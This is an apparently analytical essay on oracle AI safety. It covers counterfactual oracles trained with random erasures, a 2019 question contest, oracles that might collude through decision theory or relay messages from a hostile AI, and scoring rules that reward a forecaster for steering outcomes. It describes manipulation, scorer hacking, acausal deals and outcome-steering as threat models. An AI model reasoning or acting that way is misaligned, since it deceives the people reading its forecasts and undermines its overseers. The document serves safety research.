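Other kinds of predictor are harder to eliminate. One might try to describe the world in which nobody reads its answer, but adjust the details for their effect on real readers. The post compares this to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, who knows the fight is fictional but may choose the answer that impresses their friends.

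Erasures penalise such adjustments only as much as they reduce the answer's accuracy. Suppose profits vary around an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the oracle answers 6.1 because the higher figure suits it. Its average squared error rises from 4 to 4.01. A difference this small begins to stand out from chance only after about 6,400 scored answers, or 640,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1 per cent. Large distortions would show up much sooner, so the training limits how far the oracle can distort its answers but does not rule out small changes.

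A different approach is to alter what the oracle believes. If it doesn't know that anyone reads its answers, it has no reason to try to influence readers. According to the post, this is safer but much harder. Developers would have to find and remove the relevant knowledge inside the system, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work out its own situation, which it might do just from learning that machines can make predictions. Erasure training instead produces a system that may understand that people will read its answer, but has learned to describe a world in which they don't.

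The oracle could also describe a world with no oracles, which would stop multiple oracles from reacting to one another's forecasts. But operators can't randomly remove every oracle, so there would be no outcomes to train on. Such a world might also differ too much from ours for the answers to be useful. The post's compromise is to imagine that a much simpler oracle, with a fixed set of forecasts, has replaced the real one.

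### What the trained oracle is trying to achieve

Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not push a system towards hacking the scorer. Gradient descent makes a small change after each scored answer, in whatever direction would have reduced the error. In his view, the danger is that training might happen to produce a system with a different aim, a problem known as inner alignment.

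Dai considered two possible oracles. One tries to reduce the real difference between its forecast and the profit, and the other tries to reduce the number that the scorer records. They give the same answers as long as neither can tamper with anything, so developers can't tell from scores alone which one they have. The first kind could reduce the real difference by getting out of its box and changing the profit, a risk Dai noticed after initially thinking this kind would be safe. Developers therefore need an oracle that tries to be accurate while acting as if it could not affect the outcome, even when it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce it.

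Training may also fail to produce an oracle that cares only about the present question. In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer described an algorithm that looks episodic but isn't. After each question, it checks only the present answer, keeping the model unchanged if the answer was good and replacing it with a random new one if the answer was bad. Suppose an honest model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a manipulative model succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time by using its answers to bring about easier questions. The honest model lasts for 10 questions on average and the manipulative one for 1,000, so if the algorithm runs for long enough, it will usually be running a manipulative model.

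Ofer later withdrew the argument for gradient descent but thought it might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep successful models and discard the rest. Christiano said most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise the reward for each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried that training might first produce a system that cares about the future in general, because such a system may be simpler than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary. Dai answered that gradient descent would keep pushing such a system towards caring only about the present question.

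Dai seems right about any system that sacrifices accuracy on scored answers for the sake of later ones, since each sacrifice increases its error. But a system that is waiting for a worthwhile opportunity to make such a sacrifice gives the same answers as a short-sighted one, so training has nothing to correct. In the comments on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a co-author considers a short-sighted oracle more likely but knows of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

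Even a short-sighted oracle could take part in a long plan if it reasoned about copies of itself. If separate runs of the same program were answering many questions at once, each run might reason that the others will decide whatever it decides. It could then accept a slightly worse score on its own question to make the others' questions easier, expecting them to do the same for it. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would not do this. The two oracles would behave identically on training questions that offer no chance to cooperate, so this is another difference that may not show up in the training data.

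Dai lists other problems that would remain even if the oracle cared only about its score on the present question. It might be unable to predict people exactly and fall back on an approximation, which could behave like a human-like agent with non-human values. It might also predict that someone hostile will control the scores by the time the operators compute them. Suppose a forecast will be scored in ten years, and the oracle expects a hostile government to take over the scoring system by then and reward forecasts that helped it. The oracle would have a reason to help that government now. Dai also describes a stranger version in which the oracle concludes that it is in a simulation whose operators will change its scores. Questions that the operators can score within days leave less time for a takeover, but they don't help if the oracle believes it is in a simulation.

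## Asking for messages people would have written: the 2019 question contest

The counterfactual oracle works best when the answer is a number that a program can check, but people would mostly want research, plans and warnings from a very capable system. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get this kind of help from a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle without adding to the risk. People entered by posting a comment before the end of August 2019.

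After seeing some entries, he added a rule that each one must state how long the episode lasts and how the operators will score the answer by the end of it. Many attractive questions don't satisfy this rule. One entrant wanted to ask "What is good?", and another commenter pointed out that whoever scored the answer would already need a definition of good.

Armstrong announced the winners the following June, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020).

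| Prize | Winner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | Predicting work that people would have done |
| $350, low-bandwidth oracle (shared) | Wei Dai and William_S | Locating evidence of crime; finding flaws in a plan |
| $150 | cousin_it | Showing how a hostile AI could pass messages back through several oracles |
| $50 | Evan Hubinger | Using the oracle to help a person answer harder questions |
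| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Measuring how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | An outline of the issues around oracles |

In a comment on Armstrong's *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Dai suggested reserving some of the prize money for people who found flaws in the entries. $200 went to cousin_it and Christiano for doing roughly that.

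### Choosing from a list

William_S's entry is for people who have a plan for building a safe AI and want to know what is wrong with it. They list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle chooses one. They pick another at random, spend a fixed time thinking about both, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke had suggested the same kind of comparison for research funding. The comparison suits criticism particularly well, because people can often recognise a flaw once they look in the right place. However, they may also reward a line of thought that only seems insightful, a risk acknowledged in a similar entry.

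Dai's winning entry was to ask the oracle where police should look for evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. The police would search that place and investigate further only if they found something. The oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime turned out to be. Dai thought this could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

The list of possible answers is long, though. A grid of 10-metre squares covering the Earth has about 5 trillion entries, so naming one takes 42 bits, compared with five in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Nobody could work out in advance what would happen if the police searched each square.

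### Reading next year's research today

Armstrong thought the best entries for the counterfactual oracle were those that asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Suppose a team wants to solve a problem in AI safety:

1. The team commits itself to working on the problem for a year if there is an erasure, and then writing a report.
2. The oracle writes a prediction of that report.
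3. If there is no erasure, the team reads the prediction at once.
4. If there is an erasure, the team does the year's work without seeing the prediction, and a program compares the prediction with the finished report.

With an erasure rate of 1 in 100, a team that asks 100 such questions can expect to read 99 reports and do the work itself for the other one. It could also use each report as the starting point for the next question. Ten questions in a row would give it the results of ten years' research, with a 90 per cent chance that no erasure interrupts the series.

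This requires a very capable oracle, because it has to work out for itself whatever the team would have discovered. Even then, the reports are only as good as the team. One commenter made this point about a similar scheme, in which the oracle has to predict an expert's essay.

Dai's version asks for the most popular posts on the AI Alignment Forum during some future period. In cousin_it's version, the questioners promise to wait a week after an erasure and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. They don't have to know what to ask, since the message could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the location of a disaster.

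Another entry delays the message so that people can use it as an alarm. Suppose a team plans a year of research and would realise by the end that it should have stopped after eight months. The oracle predicts that date, and an automatic system sends the warning when the date arrives. If there is an erasure, the warning never comes, and the team finds out why only at the end of the year. The first eight months are therefore the same with or without an erasure, and the team keeps the useful results from them.

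Dai warned that these predictions could miss a disaster that destroyed the oracle or its scoring system, because the oracle would get no reward for predicting it. A reassuring prediction could therefore give people a false sense of security.

### Scoring a text

A program can easily subtract one profit figure from another, but comparing two research reports is harder. Dai proposed using a machine-learning model to measure their similarity. He noted that the oracle might write text that attacks this model, in which case the operators would need a simpler measure.

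A similarity score can also favour vague reports. Suppose the team is equally likely to conclude that a method works or that it fails. A prediction scores 1 if it reaches the same conclusion as the real report, 0.2 if it reaches the opposite one, and 0.7 if it is noncommittal. Predicting either conclusion scores 0.6 on average, so the oracle writes a noncommittal report, even though nobody on the team would have written one.

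The logarithmic scoring rule avoids this problem. The oracle gives a probability for each possible next word, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words in the real report. The oracle scores best by giving the probabilities it believes, and the program can then draw a report at random from those probabilities. Half the reports it draws will conclude that the method works and half that it fails. The team would want to read several to see how uncertain the oracle is, but reading more reports increases another risk, which arises if someone else writes the report.

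### A long answer from a chain of short ones

One entry uses erasures to get a long answer from low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose engineers want 100 bits of advice about designing a processor. They ask 20 oracles in turn. Each oracle sees the earlier answers and picks its own answer from a list of 32 messages, so each answer carries five bits. If an answer is not erased, the oracle gets no reward, and the engineers read the answer and ask the next oracle.

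They stop at the first erasure. They then choose a message l at random from the list, build a processor using the earlier advice and l, and measure its performance, R(l). If the hidden answer is o, the oracle that gave it earns

R′(o) = R(l) if o = l, and −∞ otherwise.

This rule doesn't work as written, because the random message will probably differ from o, which gives every answer an expected reward of −∞. Setting the reward for a mismatch to zero fixes this, provided R is never negative. After an erasure, each answer then has an expected reward of R(o)/32, so the oracle chooses the message with the highest expected performance.

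The engineers build at most one processor, whereas scoring 20 ordinary low-bandwidth oracles could require one for each answer. With ε at 1 in 100, they get all 100 bits 82 per cent of the time. The arrangement also discourages oracles from colluding to split a message between them, because an oracle is rewarded only if the chain stops at its answer, so it gains nothing by starting a message for later oracles to finish.

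But the engineers read l and act on it, so an answer can still earn a high score through its effect on them. The entry accepts that each oracle is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth one, and claims only that the full advice is much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. That claim seems right if each oracle treats the others' answers as fixed.

### When a hostile AI writes the report

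A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but whoever writes the text it predicts might have one. Suppose that, during the year after an erasure, a hostile AI takes control and writes the team's report. An accurate oracle will predict that report, and if there is no erasure, the team will read it. Even though the oracle hasn't lied or made a mistake, the report might contain an ingenious design that leads the team to build the hostile AI a year early.

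It's unclear why the hostile AI would write a message. It already controls its own world, and the message could only help it in a world where the erasure didn't happen. Dai pointed out that it would have to give something up in its own world for the sake of the other one.

Decision theorists study this kind of choice in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks a player for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the player $10,000, but only if it expected the player to pay on tails. Theorists disagree about whether the player should pay. The hostile AI, however, would only have to write a text, so even a slight interest in the other world might be enough to make it do so.

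Cousin_it noticed that oracles could pass such a message back through time. Suppose a hostile AI would appear in 2050, and people use oracles to predict reports two years ahead. If they ask for a report in 2049, the oracle predicts what the AI would write in 2051, and they may build the AI in 2049 after reading it. If they ask in 2048, the oracle predicts a report from 2050, when the AI built in 2049 would already exist. The same steps can repeat back towards the present. Shorter predictions don't break this chain if they still overlap.

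He concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers. But he later accepted that people could break the chain if, after an erasure, they used no oracles until the period covered by the hidden prediction had ended. This is a stricter form of the rule against asking again, and everyone would have to follow it. The original danger would also remain, since a hostile AI that appeared during that period could still write the report.

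Dai replied that a complete ban was too strict, because the risk depends on how likely such an AI is. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, and its message would always succeed. Reading a report from a year ahead then carries a 1 per cent risk, while reading one from a week ahead carries about 0.02 per cent. If a team reads 100 independently drawn reports from a month ahead, the total risk is about 8 per cent, the same as the risk of a hostile AI appearing over about eight years. That risk could be worth taking if the reports helped to prevent a hostile AI, but not if the team only wanted lottery numbers. Reading fewer reports, or reports from less far ahead, reduces the risk.

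The operators can also make the author more trustworthy. Dai suggested predicting posts on a private forum used by a safety research team, which would be easier to secure than a public one. Since erasures are rare, the operators could spend heavily on security whenever one happens.

Gurkenglas proposed that nobody should read the texts. A program would draw 100 of them, count how many had some feature, such as sounding panicked, and add random noise to the count. The noise can ensure that changing one text alters the probability of any result by at most about 1 per cent. Ten hostile texts could then alter it by at most about 10 per cent (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10). Dai objected that this would rule out many of the most useful questions, including all of his own entries. A team might learn from a noisy count that a line of research will succeed, but not how it will succeed.

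### The same problem in language models

The problem of a hostile author also arises in a proposal for using large language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a predictor of text that someone might collect from the world. The prompt is evidence about which text to predict. To get advanced safety research, a user might supply the heading of a forum post from 2050 and read the model's predicted continuation.

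The heading can make a large difference. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The prompt changed the kind of document the model predicted, though this doesn't show that the model could have supplied a solution.

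If the model actually predicts text from 2050, that text may be written by hostile AIs. Hubinger and colleagues thought the models of the time mostly predicted text from a different version of the present instead. For example, one model often classified newspaper extracts as fake when they were dated after 2022, but as genuine when the same extracts had earlier dates.

Predicting the present could be even more dangerous if the user asks for something very unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people solving the alignment problem this year, and 1 in 100,000 to a hostile AI already existing and publishing a fake solution. If the prompt indicates that someone has published a solution, the chance that a hostile AI wrote it rises to 1 in 11. The contest entries avoid this problem when the team asks for whatever it would write, whether or not it succeeds.

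Hubinger and colleagues recommend predicting people who do difficult work without AI. But a user can only give the model observations, such as a date and a web address, and can't stipulate that a human wrote the text. A hostile AI could fake those observations. Random erasure gives operators more control, because the team actually writes the report after an erasure, and the operators can keep AI out of the building. A team would have lost little by excluding AI in 2019, but it would now have to give up tools like the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release.

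### Oracles that reason about one another

Like a hostile government that might take over the scoring system, a hostile AI could give an oracle a motive to manipulate people. After an erasure, the AI could make a stored profit forecast come true only if the forecast's last few digits contained a message that would have helped to create the AI. Rounding the forecast would leave less room for such a message.

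Armstrong pointed out that two counterfactual oracles could make a similar deal even if no hostile AI would otherwise appear. Each oracle's answer would contain the design of an AI that will reward the other oracle. An oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its own answer, but in most of those cases people still read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose an honest answer normally earns 0.8 after an erasure and a manipulative one earns 0. But if people have read the other oracle's design for an AI and built it, that AI gives an oracle 1 if its hidden answer was manipulative and 0 if it was honest. If each answer has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being erased, the first oracle's expected reward over 10,000 questions is as follows.

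| First oracle | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 99 |

The first oracle's choice depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to compare its options. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what its own choice would cause, so it takes the other oracle's answer as given. If it expects that answer to be honest, it also answers honestly, because 80 is better than 0.

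Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. If an oracle follows this theory and believes that a similar oracle will make the same choice, it compares only 80 with 99 and therefore chooses manipulation. In *Acausal Trade*, Fox traces this kind of cooperation to debates about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

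A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a related danger for an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence. If it gives an answer that would help free other oracles, it may conclude that similar oracles have already done the same. It would then think it more likely that one of them will free it in the moments before its shutdown. Episodic reward doesn't prevent this, because the oracle expects to benefit during the current question.

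Using causal decision theory for one oracle doesn't solve the problem either. If the other oracle commits itself to manipulation and the first can predict this, the first compares 99 with 0.8 and joins in. *A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* explains that results about using oracles safely still hold within their own models, which leave out trades like this.

### An oracle that rejects every deal

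Armstrong's proposed repair is an oracle that decides in two steps. It first assumes that it and any copy or prediction of it will give a harmless default answer, such as a blank, and works out how the other oracles would respond to this. It then treats their answers as fixed and chooses its own best answer.

In the example, a second oracle that expects a blank has nothing to gain from manipulation, so it answers honestly. The first oracle then compares 80 with 0 and answers honestly too. It doesn't need to distinguish a fair trade from extortion, because it rejects both. With more than two oracles, the repair can still work if one makes deals, provided all the others follow this rule.

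The repair fails against an oracle that would choose manipulation whatever happened, because the first oracle would take that answer as fixed and earn 99 by choosing manipulation too. Other oracles therefore have an incentive to pretend that they would always choose manipulation. The first oracle must recognise this bluff, and also notice if an earlier AI built its partner to always choose manipulation so that the first oracle would join in.

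The rule has other drawbacks. The oracle predicts how others would respond if it sent a blank message, but it will actually send something else, so its predictions may be wrong. Armstrong also expects that such an oracle would have an incentive to replace itself with one that could make deals, so developers would have to make sure the rule stayed in place. The oracle must also be certain which oracle it is. Ofer, who had also commented on Dai's post about counterfactual oracles, objected that a trained model might not be able to rule out that a distant superintelligence was simulating it.

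A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to train an oracle to follow a chosen decision theory. In the contest discussion, Christiano criticised arguments that infer what a trained system will do from what would earn the most reward. He wanted arguments about which systems training would select. His criticism counts against both the repair and the assumption that oracles would make these deals at all.

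In Hubinger's contest entry, a person answers the question after an erasure, with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program rewards the oracle for predicting that person's answer. Dai worried that the oracle might use its answers to the smaller questions to make the main answer easier to predict. Rewarding the oracle only when there were erasures at every level would prevent this, but people would then have to answer everything themselves. If each question were split into five, four times over, they would have 781 questions to answer.

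Hubinger then tried to discourage cooperation by subtracting the average error on the other questions from the error on each one, so that the oracle's separate runs couldn't all gain together. But he noticed that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Gradient descent would therefore make the same changes to the oracle with or without the subtraction, even though an oracle that deliberately minimised the adjusted error would have no reason to cooperate.

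Operators who control all the oracles could more simply use the shared random draw, which would also stop rival oracles from predicting the effects of each other's forecasts. Whenever one answer was scored, nobody would read any of the answers, so nobody would build the AI that was supposed to reward the manipulation. In the example, an honest answer would then earn 80 and a manipulative one 0, whatever the other oracle did. The operators could also make sure that the oracles' episodes never overlap. Rival companies would have to agree to these precautions, but neither requires anyone to control how an oracle reasons about its peers.

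## Scoring an oracle whose answers change the outcome

Hiding the scored answers removes an oracle's incentive to steer its readers, but the published forecast can then be wrong because it predicts what would happen if nobody read it. A newspaper or central bank may want a forecast that stays accurate after publication. The operators then let people read every answer and reward the oracle for accurate ones.

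The function f(p) gives the true probability of an event after the oracle publishes the forecast p. If the forecast has no influence, f(p) is the same for every p. Otherwise, the only accurate forecasts are the fixed points, where p = f(p).

### When a published forecast can be accurate

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. Since f(p) is a probability, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

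There is only one fixed point if changing the forecast by one percentage point always changes the true probability by less than one point. If there were two, moving the forecast from one to the other would change the probability by the same amount, which the condition rules out. In the bank-run example, a one-point change in a forecast near 60 per cent changes the probability by more than one point, so three fixed points are possible.

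If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and the outbreak doesn't happen. Otherwise, the government does nothing and the outbreak is certain.

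### Why the accurate report may not pay best

Even if there is exactly one accurate forecast, a proper scoring rule may reward a different one. After the oracle publishes p, its expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The second term is zero at a fixed point, but a small error may be worth accepting if it reduces the first.

Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3p. The accurate report is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429. Substituting f into the formula gives an expected squared error of

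0.3 − 0.3p + 0.4p²

This is smallest at p = 0.375. After that report, the true probability is 0.4125, so the oracle has understated the risk by almost four percentage points. Understating the risk makes the event slightly less likely and therefore easier to predict.

Stronger influence can make the problem much worse. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the accurate report is 0.5, and the expected squared error is

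0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

The expected penalty is largest at 0.5, so the accurate report gets the worst score. The scoring rule gives the oracle no reason to prefer a report of 0 or 1 over the other, although a report of 0 reduces the probability to 10 per cent and a report of 1 raises it to 90 per cent.

The table compares these reports with those in the bank-run example, using the response curve that Oesterheld and colleagues assume.

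| Response to the forecast | Report | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3p | 0.429 (accurate) | 0.429 | 0.2449 |
| | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0.2438 |
| f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.5 (accurate) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Bank run | 0.1 (accurate) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| | 0.9 (accurate) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The two accurate bank forecasts get the same score, but neither gets the highest score. An oracle that maximised its score would announce that a run was certain, and the resulting panic would make a run 94.6 per cent likely.

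### The condition for the best-paid report

The same trade-off arises with any proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when the true probability really is p. If the true probability is q instead, the expected score is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), the same tangent-line formula that scored the counterfactual oracle's profit forecasts. Here q is f(p). If the best-paid report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score must be zero there, which gives the condition

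G″(p)(p − f(p)) = G′(p)f′(p)

The left side measures the marginal cost of inaccuracy, and the right side the marginal benefit of influencing the event. For squared error, the condition becomes

p − f(p) = (p − ½)f′(p)

At p = 0.375 in the first example, both sides of the condition equal −0.0375. The condition only identifies candidates, since the report of 0.5 in the second example also satisfies it but gets the lowest score.

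The left side is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point can be the highest-scoring report only if the right side is also zero. Under squared error, this means that the fixed point is exactly one half or that small changes in the forecast have no effect there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response is drawn at random from a suitably varied family, there is zero probability that the highest-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

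Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a response function that dampens the forecast and has no other fixed point, but under which another report scores higher.

### How large the error can be

The condition also limits how far the best-paid report can be from the truth. Let L be the largest change in the true probability, in percentage points, that a one-point change in the forecast can cause. For a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound is

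|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

For squared error, the right side is L times the distance between p and one half, so it is at most L/2. With L = 0.3, the oracle can be wrong by up to 15 percentage points. This worst case occurs when f(p) = 0.15 + 0.3p. The accurate forecast is about 21 per cent, but the report with the best expected score is 0 per cent, and the event then happens 15 per cent of the time.

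The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22L, or just under 7 percentage points in this case. It also discourages reports of exactly 0 or 1, because a forecaster who rules out something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. But the oracle still has an incentive to steer the outcome. In the second example, the reports with the highest expected scores under the logarithmic score are about 0.037 and 0.963, which lead to true probabilities of about 13 and 87 per cent.

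If L is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 − L gives a limit on how far the report can be from the fixed point. This limit is useless when L is close to 1. With f(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p, the accurate report is 0.5, but a report of 0 scores better and is wrong by only one percentage point. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would probably find nothing wrong, even though reporting 0 instead of 0.5 lowered the event's probability from 50% to 1%.

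Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations using squared error. For yes-or-no questions where the true probability changed linearly with the forecast, the worst errors matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the errors were smaller, because the true probability followed the forecast closely and the oracle could only report values from 0 to 1.

For questions with five possible outcomes, 948 of 1,000 randomly generated responses produced results. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five true ones, averaged 0.100, which is the distance produced by moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The general bound on the error was much too high, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average.

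Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the oracle's influence (0.31). An operator therefore can't assume that an oracle with little influence will be accurate. The responses to the oracle were randomly generated, though, and nobody knows how closely they resemble people's reactions to real forecasts.

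### Scoring rules designed to reduce the error

For yes-or-no questions, the operators can make the error as small as they like with an exponential scoring rule. The bound depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, which is always 1/K if G′(p) = e^(Kp), so the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.3 and K = 30, the error is at most one percentage point, and in the first example the report with the highest expected score is about 0.443, which makes the true probability 0.433.

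The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the true probability. With K at 30, a small misreport is penalized about 150 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster might lose millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in another. An AI trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

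The exponential rule also favours events that happen, so in the bank example it gives the highest score to a report close to 90 per cent. Operators who prefer 10 per cent could instead ask for the probability that the bank survives, which would make the rule favour survival. They would need to know in advance which outcome is better, and if the question has a good fixed point between two bad ones, neither version will lead the oracle to it.

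No scoring rule gives the same guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, the oracle can only move its report up or down a single scale, but with three it can also change the report without changing the score that an honest report would earn. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a case where such changes push the true probabilities towards an easier prediction. A noticeably inaccurate report then earns the highest expected score. When the oracle's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to that influence.

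### Training that ignores the oracle's influence

All these results assume that the oracle chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking its own influence into account. Researchers call such a report performatively optimal. An oracle could instead treat the outcome's probability as fixed while choosing its report. A report p* is performatively stable if no other report would score better given the probability f(p*) that p* produced. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, where p* = f(p*).

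A simple way to find a fixed point is to publish a forecast, measure the true probability, publish that as the next forecast, and repeat. In the first example, a starting forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.48, 0.444, 0.433 and 0.430, close to the fixed point of 0.429. This always works if any change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the true probability.

Ordinary gradient training has a similar effect. After each outcome, it moves the forecast slightly towards what happened. If the oracle reports 0.375 in the first example, the event happens 41.25 per cent of the time, so the average adjustment is upwards. The average adjustment is zero only at 0.429. Training therefore moves the oracle away from the report with the highest expected score, because the adjustments don't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome.

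Developers would get a different result if they used reinforcement learning, which tries various reports and reinforces those that score well. The oracle would then learn to report 0.375 in the first example and 0 or 1 in the second. The training method can therefore matter as much as the scoring rule.

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers can accidentally reintroduce the incentive. If they try many training set-ups and keep the one whose oracle earns the highest total score, this tends to select oracles that steer the outcome. Even a sound training method doesn't guarantee that the trained system will follow the same rule on new questions.

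There are two other ways to get accurate forecasts. The first is to judge the oracle by its regret, the difference between its score and that of an expert who knows the true probability after each forecast. The expert is scored on the outcomes that the oracle's forecasts produced, so the oracle can't reduce its regret by making events easier to predict. Under some technical conditions, its average regret falls to zero if and only if its average error does. The second is to use a prediction market with many small traders. None of them can move the market forecast much, so they have little reason to consider how it affects the outcome, and the market settles near a fixed point, where the forecast matches the probability that results from it.

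These methods remove the oracle's incentive to choose a fixed point based on its score, but they don't determine which one it reaches. In the bank example, repeated publication leads from a first forecast of 50 per cent to 10 per cent, but from 70 per cent to 90 per cent. Whether the bank survives may then depend on the oracle's first guess. This is safer than having an oracle deliberately look for the most predictable outcome, but a first guess is still a poor way to decide whether a bank survives.

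### Paying a salary and auditing the forecaster

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan studies an oracle that should report p, the probability of the event before the oracle says anything. In the drift model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, so p is also the fixed point. Both worked examples fit this model, with p equal to 0.429 in one and 0.5 in the other.

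Chan also considers a reversion model, in which extreme forecasts push the probability towards one half. If a newspaper declares an election almost certain, for instance, the favourite's supporters may stay at home. The probability after a forecast r is

4(r − ½)² × ½ + (1 − 4(r − ½)²) × p

Suppose the favourite originally has an 80 per cent chance. Publishing 80 per cent reduces it to about 69 per cent. The fixed point is about 73 per cent, but under squared error the oracle scores best by reporting about 68 per cent, after which the true chance is 76 per cent. Understating the favourite's lead helps preserve it, whereas in the drift model the oracle exaggerates the lead. Chan proves that under both models, no strictly proper rule makes the original probability the best report unless that probability is 0, one half or 1.

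His remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and penalize it if an audit finds a misreport. The expected penalty grows with the difference between the report and the original probability, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly p. Adding audits to a proper scoring rule is less effective. In the first worked example, an expected penalty of twice the squared difference raises the best-paid report from 0.375 to about 0.420, and no finite penalty raises it to 0.429.

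The fixed salary gives the right incentive only because of the audit. Investigators can subpoena a bank's internal forecasts and compare them with what it published. Chan says it is unclear how to impose a penalty for misreporting on an algorithm. The audit must also be more likely to detect larger misreports, which requires auditors to know something about the right answer. If the oracle knows more than its auditors, they would need a way to read its beliefs directly.

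The choice of target is also open to question. In the election example, an oracle that reported 80 per cent would pass the audit, but its forecast would be wrong once people had read it, just as a counterfactual oracle's would be.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Boeken and colleagues avoid impossible questions by asking for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each way people might respond. In their Covid example, the oracle can report that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. That forecast is correct whatever the government does after reading it.

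Conditioning works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if its probability given the response doesn't depend on the forecast. They prove that if the designers know only which variables influence which, only this condition guarantees a correct forecast.

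The conditions can easily miss one of the ways a forecast affects the outcome. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightened them, the oracle has to condition on their behaviour as well as on government policy. A patient who hears that a treatment nearly always works may take it more reliably, so the forecast affects recovery even after the hospital has chosen the treatment. Adding more conditions can solve this, but may make the answer useless. For example, a newspaper learns little from a forecast that the bank will fail if its depositors withdraw more money than it has.

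When the condition holds, the success rate of each response is the same whatever the oracle forecasts. One round of training can therefore be enough if the data include every response, and retraining on later results gives the same forecasts.

### Why proper scoring still fails

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it may not get the best score. Suppose a hospital can use treatment A, which cures 50 per cent of patients, or treatment B, which cures 25 per cent, and it chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle instead reports 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, the hospital chooses B and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19.

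The oracle gets a better score by directing patients to the worse treatment, B, because its results are easier to predict. The forecast for B is perfectly accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for A because no patient receives that treatment. Checking every recorded result would therefore not reveal any error.

The forecast that people do test can also be false. Suppose the hospital uses B only if the forecast for A is at most 40 per cent and the forecast for B is at least 40 per cent. An oracle that reports 40 per cent for both has an expected squared error of 0.21, which is lower than the 0.25 it gets by telling the truth. This incentive remains even if the hospital chooses treatments at random for a third of patients, because the honest report then has an expected squared error of about 0.24 and the false one about 0.22.

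Boeken and colleagues turn this into a general impossibility result for any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, they construct a reader who chooses the easy option only after hearing that wrong forecast, so the oracle scores best by giving it. No such rule can therefore guarantee correct forecasts for every possible reader, even if the target is forecast-invariant.

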